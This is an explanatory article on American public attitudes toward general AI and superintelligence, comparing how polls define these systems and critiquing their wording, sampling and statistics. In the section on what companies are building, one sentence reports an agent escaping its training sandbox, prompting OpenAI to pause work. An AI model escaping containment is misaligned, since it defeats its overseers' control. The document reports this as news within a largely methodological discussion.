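# Public attitudes toward artificial general intelligence and the case against building it

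## What do "general AI", "superintelligence" and "narrow tools" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is an artificial intelligence system that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as capable people. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, but for years few people outside computer science noticed it. Demis Hassabis told Fortune that when he and others started the laboratory DeepMind in 2010, they wanted it to be the first company to build AGI. Google later bought DeepMind, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have since announced similar aims.

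Supporters expect such systems to speed up medicine, science and economic growth. Opponents fear mass unemployment, concentrated power and loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. Some want companies to build only narrow tools. Pollsters have asked the public about such systems since at least 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Pollsters describe the systems in quite different ways, and the meaning of the answers depends on the description.

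### Tools, agents and general systems

A narrow tool is an AI system that performs a limited set of tasks under a person's direction. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A biologist can use the prediction to plan an experiment, but AlphaFold cannot run the experiment or write a grant application.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps it chooses itself. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg describes how his agent plans recipes for weekend baking with his eight-year-old daughter, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions while they bake.

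General AI has no undisputed example, so pollsters have to describe it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's US survey *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*. The survey used the phrase "expert-level AI" and described autonomous systems that could carry out original research from start to finish, treat patients as well as specialist doctors, draft binding contracts, teach university courses and learn entirely new skills. It called superintelligence "superhuman AI", with examples that included planning that outmanoeuvres whole human organisations and designing better AI systems.

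People draw the boundary between general AI and superintelligence in different places, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft AI, has changed where he draws it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) lists a definition from his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, under which AGI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described AGI as the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks, and used "superintelligence" for AI that goes far beyond that. A system that only matched human performance could therefore count as AGI under his 2025 definition but not his 2023 one.

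### Capability, breadth and independence

Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish how capable a system is, how many tasks it covers and how independently it acts. In 2023 a team led by Meredith Morris at Google DeepMind proposed grading capability and breadth separately. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "competent" system in this scheme performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, counts as a narrow virtuoso system.

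Morris and colleagues allowed only two values for breadth, narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, records Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection to this. They used five levels instead, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. A system at the top level can do all human cognitive tasks in every domain. The finer scale suits today's chatbots better, since they can do a far wider range of tasks than AlphaGo but may still be unable to do everything a person can.

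Independence can vary while the other two stay fixed. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO solved 85% of a set of very difficult published medical cases, by Suleyman's account, where human doctors reached about 20% at best. That is very high capability in one field, and a doctor can still make every decision about the patient. Suleyman proposes to build "humanist superintelligence" on this pattern, specific to a domain and with real limits on autonomy. (Suleyman's list of applications also includes an AI companion that helps its user learn, act and be productive, which is hardly a narrow product.)

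The best-known definitions combine the three properties differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* leaves autonomy out of its definition and treats the ability to act as something developers may add to AGI. Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which concerns only performance.

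| Term and source | How capable | How many tasks | How independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI | Outperforms humans | Most economically valuable work | Highly autonomous |
| AGI, Google | At least as capable as humans | Most cognitive tasks | Not part of the definition |
| High-level machine intelligence, Zhang and Dafoe | Better than the median human at each task | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Not part of the definition |
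| Expert-level AI, Bryson Gillette | As good as skilled human experts | A wide range | Autonomous; pursues complex goals independently |
| Superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette | Significantly exceeds the best humans | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Not in the main definition, though the examples include self-improvement |

These differences make polls harder to compare. Respondents in 2018 judged a machine that beats the median worker, while those who answered Bryson Gillette in 2025 judged one that equals experts and also pursues complex goals without supervision. A fall in support between the two surveys could reflect a change of opinion or the change in description.

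*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, points out a further weakness of definitions based on performance alone: whoever makes the claim also chooses the tasks, and can widen or narrow the set afterwards. The paper also gives the practical defence of such definitions, which is that once a system produces expert-grade work across a wide span of paid jobs, insisting on a further criterion looks like metaphysics. That defence is persuasive when the worry is unemployment, because employers pay for output, but it is much weaker when the worry is loss of control, which depends heavily on what a system can do unsupervised.

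A chatbot that also runs software is hard to classify. *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes two such products: OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent, which automates presentations and office tasks with many steps, and Google's Gemini Spark, which drafts emails and manages calendars. Google calls its agents "tools" that act on people's behalf and under their supervision. Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, said of Zuckerberg's household agent, "It's not a tool". Both descriptions can be fair. These assistants are too broad to be narrow tools, even if a person approves each step. Whether one of them acts as an agent depends on its permissions, because the same model may only suggest a reply in one office and send it unprompted in another. Whether it is general AI depends instead on how well it does most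 kinds of mental work.

### What the companies say they are building

The best systems of late 2026 hold conversations on almost any subject, write software and carry out long office tasks as agents. Osmonbekov reports that companies use Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork for increasingly autonomous work. Zuckerberg writes that Meta's researchers use AI to generate new crystal structures for augmented-reality glasses and that its engineers build apps much faster than before. The systems also do things their makers did not intend. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was training it.

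OpenAI has restated its aim several times this year. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that the goal was to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". According to Euronews (2026), these principles gave AGI less emphasis than the 2018 charter had, but the company had not dropped the aim. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), its chief executive and chief scientist, listed three main goals in *Built for broad benefit*: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

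The newest statement is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman propose tracking progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it.

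Meta names superintelligence as its goal. In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced a vision to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone" in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, and the August 2026 essay repeats it. Microsoft's version has the limits that Suleyman set out in 2025, though in June 2026 he announced simply that "we're building a superintelligence lab" in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026). Google DeepMind presents AGI as where AI "ultimately" leads, and Google says it puts safety and responsibility at the heart of AGI's development.

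Anthropic's plans are similar. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the prospectus that the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. He concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI.

### Four attitudes that polls and headlines mix up

A person can dislike today's AI products and have no opinion about general AI. Turkle told Osmonbekov that Zuckerberg's household agent was "a dystopian view of a human future", because it takes over things that other people savour. That objection would apply even if AI never became more capable than it is now.

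People can want AI regulated and still be enthusiastic about it. Similarly, people who want a regulator to test medicines generally want medicines. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 82% agreed that AI, robots or both need careful management, while supporters of developing AI outnumbered opponents by almost two to one.

Others want a slowdown, which is a reduced rate of development, or a pause, which is a temporary halt. Neither means abandoning the eventual goal, and some of the people building these systems hold this view. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary. *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (Ortutay and Condon, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued for slowing development, weeks before the company filed for what could be the largest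 share offering ever. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not hold back alone and wants the whole industry to move together.

Rejecting the goal means believing that nobody should build general AI, or superintelligence, at any speed. The matching policy is a ban on development. Altman and Brockman come close to this position when they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But they are setting a condition on how to build it, and meeting that condition would not satisfy someone who rejects the goal.

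Survey questions often blur these distinctions. Bryson Gillette offered respondents "slow, heavily regulated development" as a single option, so a supporter may have wanted slowness, regulation or both. The firm also counted 64% of adults as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. That group combines the 30% of all adults who would never allow it with people who would accept it once someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable.

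### How to read a survey

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. For instance, a pollster might draw home addresses at random from a complete list. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer questionnaires, often for small rewards. It is cheaper and quicker, but nobody knows the chance that a given adult would have joined. A weakness of probability samples is that many of the people selected do not reply.

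Pollsters correct part of the imbalance by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily than others. Suppose women make up half the population but 60% of the respondents. Counting each woman's answer as 0.83 of a response and each man's as 1.25 makes each group half of the weighted total. Weighting works only for traits that the pollster has measured and knows for the whole population. If people who join online panels are keener on technology than others of the same age, sex and education, weighting by those traits won't remove that difference.

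The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the true figure merely because chance decided who was in the sample. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ give a certain answer, the margin at the usual 95% level is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters normally quote it for $p = 0.5$. With 2,000 people, the square root is 0.0112, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0219, or about 2.2 percentage points. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within 2.2 points of the true figure.

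Bryson Gillette reports exactly this figure, ±2.2%, for its 2,000 interviews. This slightly understates the margin, because the firm weighted its sample and uneven weights make a sample behave like a smaller one. If 2,000 weighted answers carry as much information as 1,400 unweighted ones, the margin grows to 2.6 points. Margins are wider still for subgroups. The respondents who scored lowest on knowledge of AI were 15% of the sample, about 300 people, which implies a margin of about 5.7 points before accounting for weights. The formula also assumes random selection from the population. Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through a panel and calls them all randomly selected, but the panel is made up of volunteers, so a random draw from it is not a random sample of the population.

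The margin of error does not cover errors caused by wording. Before Bryson Gillette's respondents gave their views on superhuman AI, they read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. If that sentence alarmed people, interviewing more than the 2,000 in the sample would have shrunk the margin without removing this effect. The margin also does not cover the effects of framing more broadly (the choice of words, comparisons and emphasis used to present an issue) or acquiescence (respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they see). It does not measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues.

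Pollsters can test for wording effects by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Zhang and Dafoe did this with their statement about careful management, which referred to AI for some respondents, to robots for others and to both for the rest. The answers hardly differed, which is good evidence that the choice of noun did not matter. But all three groups were asked to agree or disagree with a statement, so any tendency to agree regardless of content would have raised agreement similarly in each group.

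## Do people want general AI to be built?

Most American adults want companies to slow down or to show that advanced AI is safe before they build it. A minority oppose ever building it. In a Bryson Gillette poll in autumn 2025, 17% said nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and another 40% would accept it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 30% said nobody should ever develop it.

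Few surveys ask directly whether people want general AI to be built. Most ask how fast AI should develop or how people feel about AI in daily life, and readers can easily mistake the answers for opinions about building general AI.

### The first surveys to ask

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 adults through YouGov, a polling company that runs an opt-in panel. Respondents read a description of high-level machine intelligence and rated how strongly they supported or opposed developing it. About 31% supported it and 27% opposed it, while the other 42% chose the neutral midpoint or gave no opinion. The same people were more supportive of developing AI in general, with 41% in favour and 22% opposed.

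Only 26% of respondents thought that high-level machine intelligence would be good for humanity, including 5% who thought it would be extremely good. Another 34% expected it to be harmful, and 12% of all respondents thought it could be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction. At least 5% of the sample therefore supported building it without expecting a good result.

In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules for advanced AI, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans. It found that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. (In the same year Sentience Institute, a research non-profit, found a majority agreeing with a ban on smarter-than-human AI.)

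Opposition may well have hardened after the release of ChatGPT, but the difference between 27% in 2018 and 63% in 2023 does not show by how much, because the two polls used different questions. The 2018 question was about a machine that outperforms the median worker, while the 2023 question was about superintelligence. The 2018 question also included a neutral midpoint, which many people chose. The 2023 question was whether regulation should prevent superintelligence, which is a little different from whether people oppose its development. Some people might want the law to prevent it only until somebody knows how to control it, and the question did not separate them from people who would prevent it for good.

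### The 2025 survey of expert-level and superhuman AI

The survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 did separate them. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October, and briefed them before asking what they thought. Respondents read a definition of expert-level AI, and read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were actively working on it and that there was controversy over whether anyone should. They also read that proponents expected many benefits and critics warned of significant risks. The text on superhuman AI had the same structure, but described the benefits as "enormous" and the risks as "extreme". Respondents also rated lists of possible benefits and risks for each kind of system.

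Respondents therefore gave these opinions after a short lesson. That is reasonable for a subject many people have not thought about (44% of the sample had used AI tools minimally or not at all), but it means the results describe a slightly better-informed public than the real one. The results also depend on how fair the lesson was.

The main question was how advanced AI should develop, and respondents answered it separately for the two kinds of system.

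| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" (the firm's label) | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The firm calls respondents in the first two rows "not bought in" and those in the last two "bought in". The figures for normal business processes are the bought-in total minus the 5%, so they may be off by a percentage point because of rounding. About 4% of respondents fall into none of these groups.

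Only about one adult in six would permanently rule out expert-level AI, which is close to what people usually mean by general AI. Roughly as many would let companies go ahead and develop it. The largest group would wait for evidence that it is safe.

Opposition to superhuman AI differs from opposition to expert-level AI more in kind than in size. The share of people who are not bought in rises from 57% to 64%, with "never" answers up 13 points and conditional answers down 6. Some people who would accept expert-level AI under the right conditions evidently would not accept superhuman AI under any conditions.

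It is hard to know how much evidence of safety the conditional group would require. One person may want a few years of testing by a regulator, while another may be sure that nobody could ever confirm that a superhuman system is safe. The survey counts them together, although the second person's answer amounts to "never". People who say "never" to a pollster may also relent if a safe system appears. The survey does show whom people would trust with the decision. International scientific organisations ranked first or close to first for both kinds of system, along with national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and the companies developing AI ranked fourth.

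The survey's executive summary puts the bought-in share for expert-level AI at just under one in ten, but the detailed results give 17% in two places, and 17% is the figure to use.

The web version, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), has a more serious problem. Its highlights correctly describe the 64% as people who want superhuman AI either never developed or developed only once it is safe. A few paragraphs later, however, it gives 64% as the share who would wait for scientific agreement on safety, and mentions those who would never allow development as if they were an additional group. A reader who added that group's 30% would wrongly conclude that 94% of Americans had such reservations. In the full report, the 64% includes the 30%, and only 34% chose to wait.

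The web summary also presents only the 5% who want development as quickly as possible as supporters of the "status quo". But the survey had an option for developing AI through normal business processes, which arguably describes what companies do now. Including the people who chose it, 16% or 17% supported continuing much as now, which is still a small minority but about three times as large as the summary implies.

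In a separate set of questions, respondents rated policies individually, so they could support more than one. "Slow, heavily regulated" development was supported by 73%, while 12% opposed strong regulation. About as many supported regulating AI the way governments regulate medicines, with extensive testing before release. An immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe was supported by 64% (a different 64% from the one above). Since 73% and 64% total 137%, at least 37% of the sample must have backed both slow development and an immediate pause. These people may have wanted a pause first and slow progress later, or they may simply have liked anything that sounded cautious.

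Most people expected the technology to arrive, whether or not they wanted it. Three quarters thought someone would develop expert-level AI, and 67% thought someone would develop superhuman AI. About half expected expert-level AI within two years and superhuman AI within five. Since 64% did not support superhuman AI and 67% expected it, at least three in ten adults must have expected it without supporting it.

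The Future of Life Institute says that, to its knowledge, the poll is the first large public survey specifically about US attitudes to AGI and superintelligence. That claim is generous, because Zhang and Dafoe had asked a similar question seven years earlier. Their question was one item in a wide-ranging survey, though, and it had no option for people whose answer was "not yet".

### The polls of September 2026

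A year later, when the subject was prominent in the news, pollsters returned to it, mostly asking about the pace of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes leaders of AI companies calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and President Donald Trump resisting one for fear that China would gain an advantage.

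The most useful poll is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026. It asked adults which of four statements came closest to their view of what AI companies in the United States should do. Of those polled, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% chose slowing down, and the remaining 23% chose one of the other two statements or gave no answer.

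The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll chose an option that would let development resume once evaluation became possible, which is a lower bar than proof of safety. Someone who chose it might be happy for development to resume next year. That position differs from that of the 30% who told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

Quinnipiac also found that people who fear AI do not necessarily want to stop its development. In its poll, 38% of respondents were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Even if everyone who wanted to stop development was among that 73%, they made up only about two in five of the people concerned. The rest preferred something milder or had no view on pace.

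Far more people supported placing conditions on AI development than stopping it. Some 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed, and 91% said guardrails of some kind were important. The word "independent" probably mattered, because 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That fits the companies' low ranking in Bryson Gillette's question about who should decide.

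CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) similarly found that Americans want "to slow development but not stop it", in the words of its headline. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about AI's contribution to science, which may partly explain why stopping had less appeal.

The latest of these polls is AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders report that 27% thought the pace was about right. The margin of error is 2.9 points.

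The 64% figure is reliable, because other pollsters found almost the same result at other times of the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% said "too quickly", 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted more speed. In an Economist poll by YouGov (2026), conducted around the end of May, the figures were 65%, 22% and 1%. September's news does not seem to have changed opinion on this point, perhaps because most people had already made up their minds.

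The answer options probably explain the small difference in "too slowly". Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its sample. If this explanation is right, pushing undecided people to choose mainly adds to "about right" and "too slowly" and leaves the majority for "too quickly" unchanged.

Still, people who say companies are moving "too fast" may want general AI built more slowly or not at all. AP-NORC's question about what the government should do gives slightly more direct evidence of whether people want it. About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave that importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. But wanting human control doesn't necessarily mean opposing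 general AI, since OpenAI also says it wants human control in the same document in which it insists on building smarter AI.

Questions with only two answers are even less informative about the goal. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to take their time over AI and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs came later, and 23% wanted them to move quickly and accept mistakes. In a Fox News poll of registered voters that December, about eight in ten favored careful development and two in ten favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Neither question offered the option of stopping development, so opponents of all advanced AI had to choose the slow option, along with enthusiasts who dislike mistakes.

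### Why Pew's yearly question measures something else

Pew Research Center runs the longest regular survey series, asking whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest round, which surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026.

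| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change happened between December 2022 and August 2023, the months after ChatGPT appeared. Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and those small movements mean very little given the latest round's margin of error of 1.8 points. The first question in the series, from 2021, was worded differently. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), it used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech and pictures as examples of what they learn to do. But concern was almost identical in 2022, when Pew used the present wording, so the change of wording probably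 made little difference to the trend.

The series is good evidence of how Americans feel about the spread of AI but poor evidence of how they feel about general AI, because liking or disliking today's products does not commit anyone to a view of the goal. A chemist who enjoys using AI every day might answer "equally" while hoping that nobody ever builds a system more capable than people. The question also compares two feelings without asking what anyone should do about them. People can be more concerned than excited about something they want, such as surgery.

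Concern about the daily use of AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, even though AI went from answering questions to carrying out long tasks as an agent, and the companies became much more explicit about building superintelligence. The series does not show whether people's views of that goal also changed little, or changed without affecting answers to this question.

### Narrow tools as an alternative

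None of these questions offers a choice between general AI and narrow tools. This matters because many opponents of general AI still want narrow systems that read scans or predict how proteins fold. Someone who told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI may have wanted narrow tools instead, or less AI of every kind.

Some findings point towards a preference for tools. The title of Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes that attitude fairly well. In the August survey behind it, 59% said that the government should regulate AI strictly because of its potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. AP-NORC's figure on human control also fits. But a preference for human control concerns how independently AI should act, not how many tasks it can do. A person can want humans in charge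 of a very general system, just as a company's owners stay in charge of employees who are cleverer than they are.

Pollsters would learn more by describing both general AI and narrow tools and asking people which they prefer. They would have to explain what each might deliver, because someone who believes that only general AI can cure cancer faces a different choice from someone who expects narrow tools to do it.

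### The answers side by side

The table shows the main results. All the samples are of American adults, though the AI Policy Institute often describes its respondents as voters.

| Survey and date | What it asked about | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Developing high-level machine intelligence | Scale from strong support to strong opposition | 31% support, 27% oppose |
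| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | For or against | 63% for |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Developing expert-level AI | From never to as quickly as possible | 17% never, 40% only once safe, 5% as quickly as possible |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Developing superhuman AI | The same | 30% never, 34% only once safe, 5% as quickly as possible |
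| CBS News, September 2026 | Pace of AI development | Included slowing and stopping | Preference for slowing over stopping |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | What US companies should do | Four statements about pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pace of AI development in the US | Too quickly, about right, too slowly | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
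| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Increased use of AI in daily life | More concerned, more excited, equally both | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |

Large majorities favour delay or conditions wherever pollsters offer them, and hardly anyone wants faster development. Only Bryson Gillette offered "never" as a separate answer, and a minority chose it both times. The estimate of that minority's size therefore depends on one survey, which used a partly volunteer sample and whose sponsor campaigns for limits on AI. A different briefing could change the 17% and 30% figures by several points, but a majority for "never" would require a much larger change.

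Many of the 63% who endorsed preventing superintelligence in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll might have accepted it once it was safe, if they had been given that option, so this clear majority may be less of an exception than it looks. Bryson Gillette's poll offered that option two years later. Almost exactly the same share of respondents was reluctant about superhuman AI, and slightly more than half of them chose "only once it is safe".

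Support for a pause was also lower when a poll offered an alternative. Bryson Gillette asked only about a pause, and 64% supported it, but only 30% chose to stop development when Quinnipiac also listed slowing down. The polls were a year apart and worded differently, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of adding that option. But someone who prefers a slowdown can sincerely support a pause when it is the only option mentioned.

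## How firm are these opinions?

Survey answers depend on the options offered, the wording of the question, what respondents know about AI and what they would have to give up. People can also hold a sincere opinion about something that hardly matters to them.

### The AIMS survey

Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* began in 2021 and mainly covers how Americans regard AI systems socially and morally. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports on a safety supplement added in 2023. The researchers surveyed 1,099 adults from commercial panels between May and July and weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

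Sentience Institute reports that 63% of respondents agreed with the statement "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Support was somewhat higher for four other bans: 64% for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems, about 70% for a ban on sentient AI, 71% for a ban on AI-enhanced humans and 72% for a ban on robot-human hybrids. Many respondents seem to have been willing to ban almost anything that sounded like science fiction, so the 63% may partly reflect general unease.

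The figure also leaves out everyone who chose "no opinion". If 10% of the sample had no opinion, 63% of the rest would be about 57% of all adults.

The researchers did not define AGI because they wanted to see how people responded to the term alone. The median respondent expected AGI in two years but "human-level AI" in five, although many researchers use the two terms to mean much the same thing. The ban statement included the words "smarter than humans", which gave respondents some guidance, but they may still have imagined quite different systems.

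*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave of the institute's survey and another supplement in 2025 but gives no new figure for the ban. The 63% is therefore a single measurement from the summer of 2023 and can't show a trend.

### Agreeing with both sides

The supplement included a statement and its opposite. Some 71% agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and 37% agreed with the same sentence when "oppose" replaced "support". If everyone had answered consistently, at most 29% could have agreed with the second version.

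The questionnaire lists both statements in the same set, and Pauketat and colleagues describe no division of the sample, so the same people apparently rated both. But Sentience Institute writes that 37% were opposed when asked "instead" about opposition, which sounds as if a separate group saw the second version.

Imagine 100 respondents with an opinion on both statements. Of these, 71 agree with the first, which leaves 29. Then 37 agree with the second, and even if all of the 29 are among them, another 8 must come from the 71 who agreed with the first:

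$$71 + 37 - 100 = 8$$

So at least 8% agreed both that they supported the regulation and that they opposed it. The true share could be higher, because for every person who disagreed with both statements, one more must have agreed with both.

Each of the survey's percentages leaves out people who had no opinion on that statement, so the 71% and the 37% may describe slightly different groups. If 10% had no opinion on the first statement and a completely different 10% had none on the second, both results could just about occur without anyone contradicting themselves. That is unlikely, since someone with no view on supporting a regulation will usually have no view on opposing it either.

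The most likely explanation is acquiescence, though some people may have misread "oppose". If exactly 8 people in 100 agree with anything, then 63 of the other 92 support slower development through regulation and 29 oppose it, so support among them is 68%. Acquiescence on this scale would have raised support by about three points, to the published 71%, far too little to create the majority.

The ban statement had no reversed version. The same correction would lower its 63% to about 60%, and then counting a tenth of the sample as having no opinion would lower it to about 54% of all adults. Acquiescence may also have been stronger for this statement, because people tend to agree more when a subject is unfamiliar. So a majority probably supported the ban in 2023, though possibly a small one.

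The survey for the Future of Life Institute shows a similar pattern. Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate several approaches to developing advanced AI, one at a time. Among daily AI users, 39% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning. Yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among those AI workers, and daily users most favored regulation similar to that for software. If AI workers supported heavy regulation as widely as all adults did (73%), at least a quarter of them supported both heavy regulation and unrestricted development. People who scored lowest on knowledge of AI were just as inconsistent. Of this group, 39% supported unrestricted development, yet an immediate pause was their second most popular approach.

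Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, can also inflate support for AI's opponents, but it cannot explain disagreement with their statements. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. In the same survey, 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits. The statements concerned AI in general, so some of these people may still reject superintelligence, but probably only a minority of Americans reject all AI on principle.

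### What happens when the wording is more neutral

In April 2023, Elsey and Moss surveyed 2,444 adults for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. They repeated questions from several recent polls, with some changes (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023).

One question was about pausing certain AI research, as an open letter had just called for. YouGov had used three wordings, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. Elsey and Moss wrote that "some" leaders had signed, and briefly gave the view of those who disagreed. They found 51% in favour and 25% against, with 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one, compared with about three to one in YouGov's polls.

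They suggest their more neutral wording explains the difference, and it may well explain part of it. But one of YouGov's versions also included a statement from the other side and still found 60% support. The AIMS supplement repeated YouGov's questions a few weeks later and found 69%. Support for essentially the same pause varied by 18 points within about four months, but was above half every time.

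On regulation, however, Elsey and Moss found more support for caution than an earlier poll had. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Elsey and Moss asked almost the same question three months later and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed.

The largest difference was over whether AI would do more good or harm. Only 9% told Monmouth that it would do more good, while 48% told Elsey and Moss so. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile machines to mind. Elsey and Moss also offered more shades of answer, so people who leaned only slightly towards "good" did not have to choose "equal". (The optimism of 2023 is a poor guide to today. In September 2026, 53% told Quinnipiac University Poll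 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% said the opposite.)

Adding a time frame also changed the answers. YouGov had asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without saying when, and 44% answered "very" or "somewhat" likely. When Elsey and Moss asked about specific periods, 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50.

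Elsey and Moss warn that some answers may be "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot because someone asked. The evidence fits this concern best for questions about good, harm and extinction, where answers shifted by 20 points or more when the question used a different description or included a deadline. Support for restraint shifted less and remained higher than opposition.

### Does knowing more make people less worried?

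Respondents who scored higher on Bryson Gillette's test of what AI could already do were more worried about superhuman AI, which suggests that opposition does not come mainly from ignorance. Among high scorers, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. The figures for AI becoming impossible to control were 77% and 52%.

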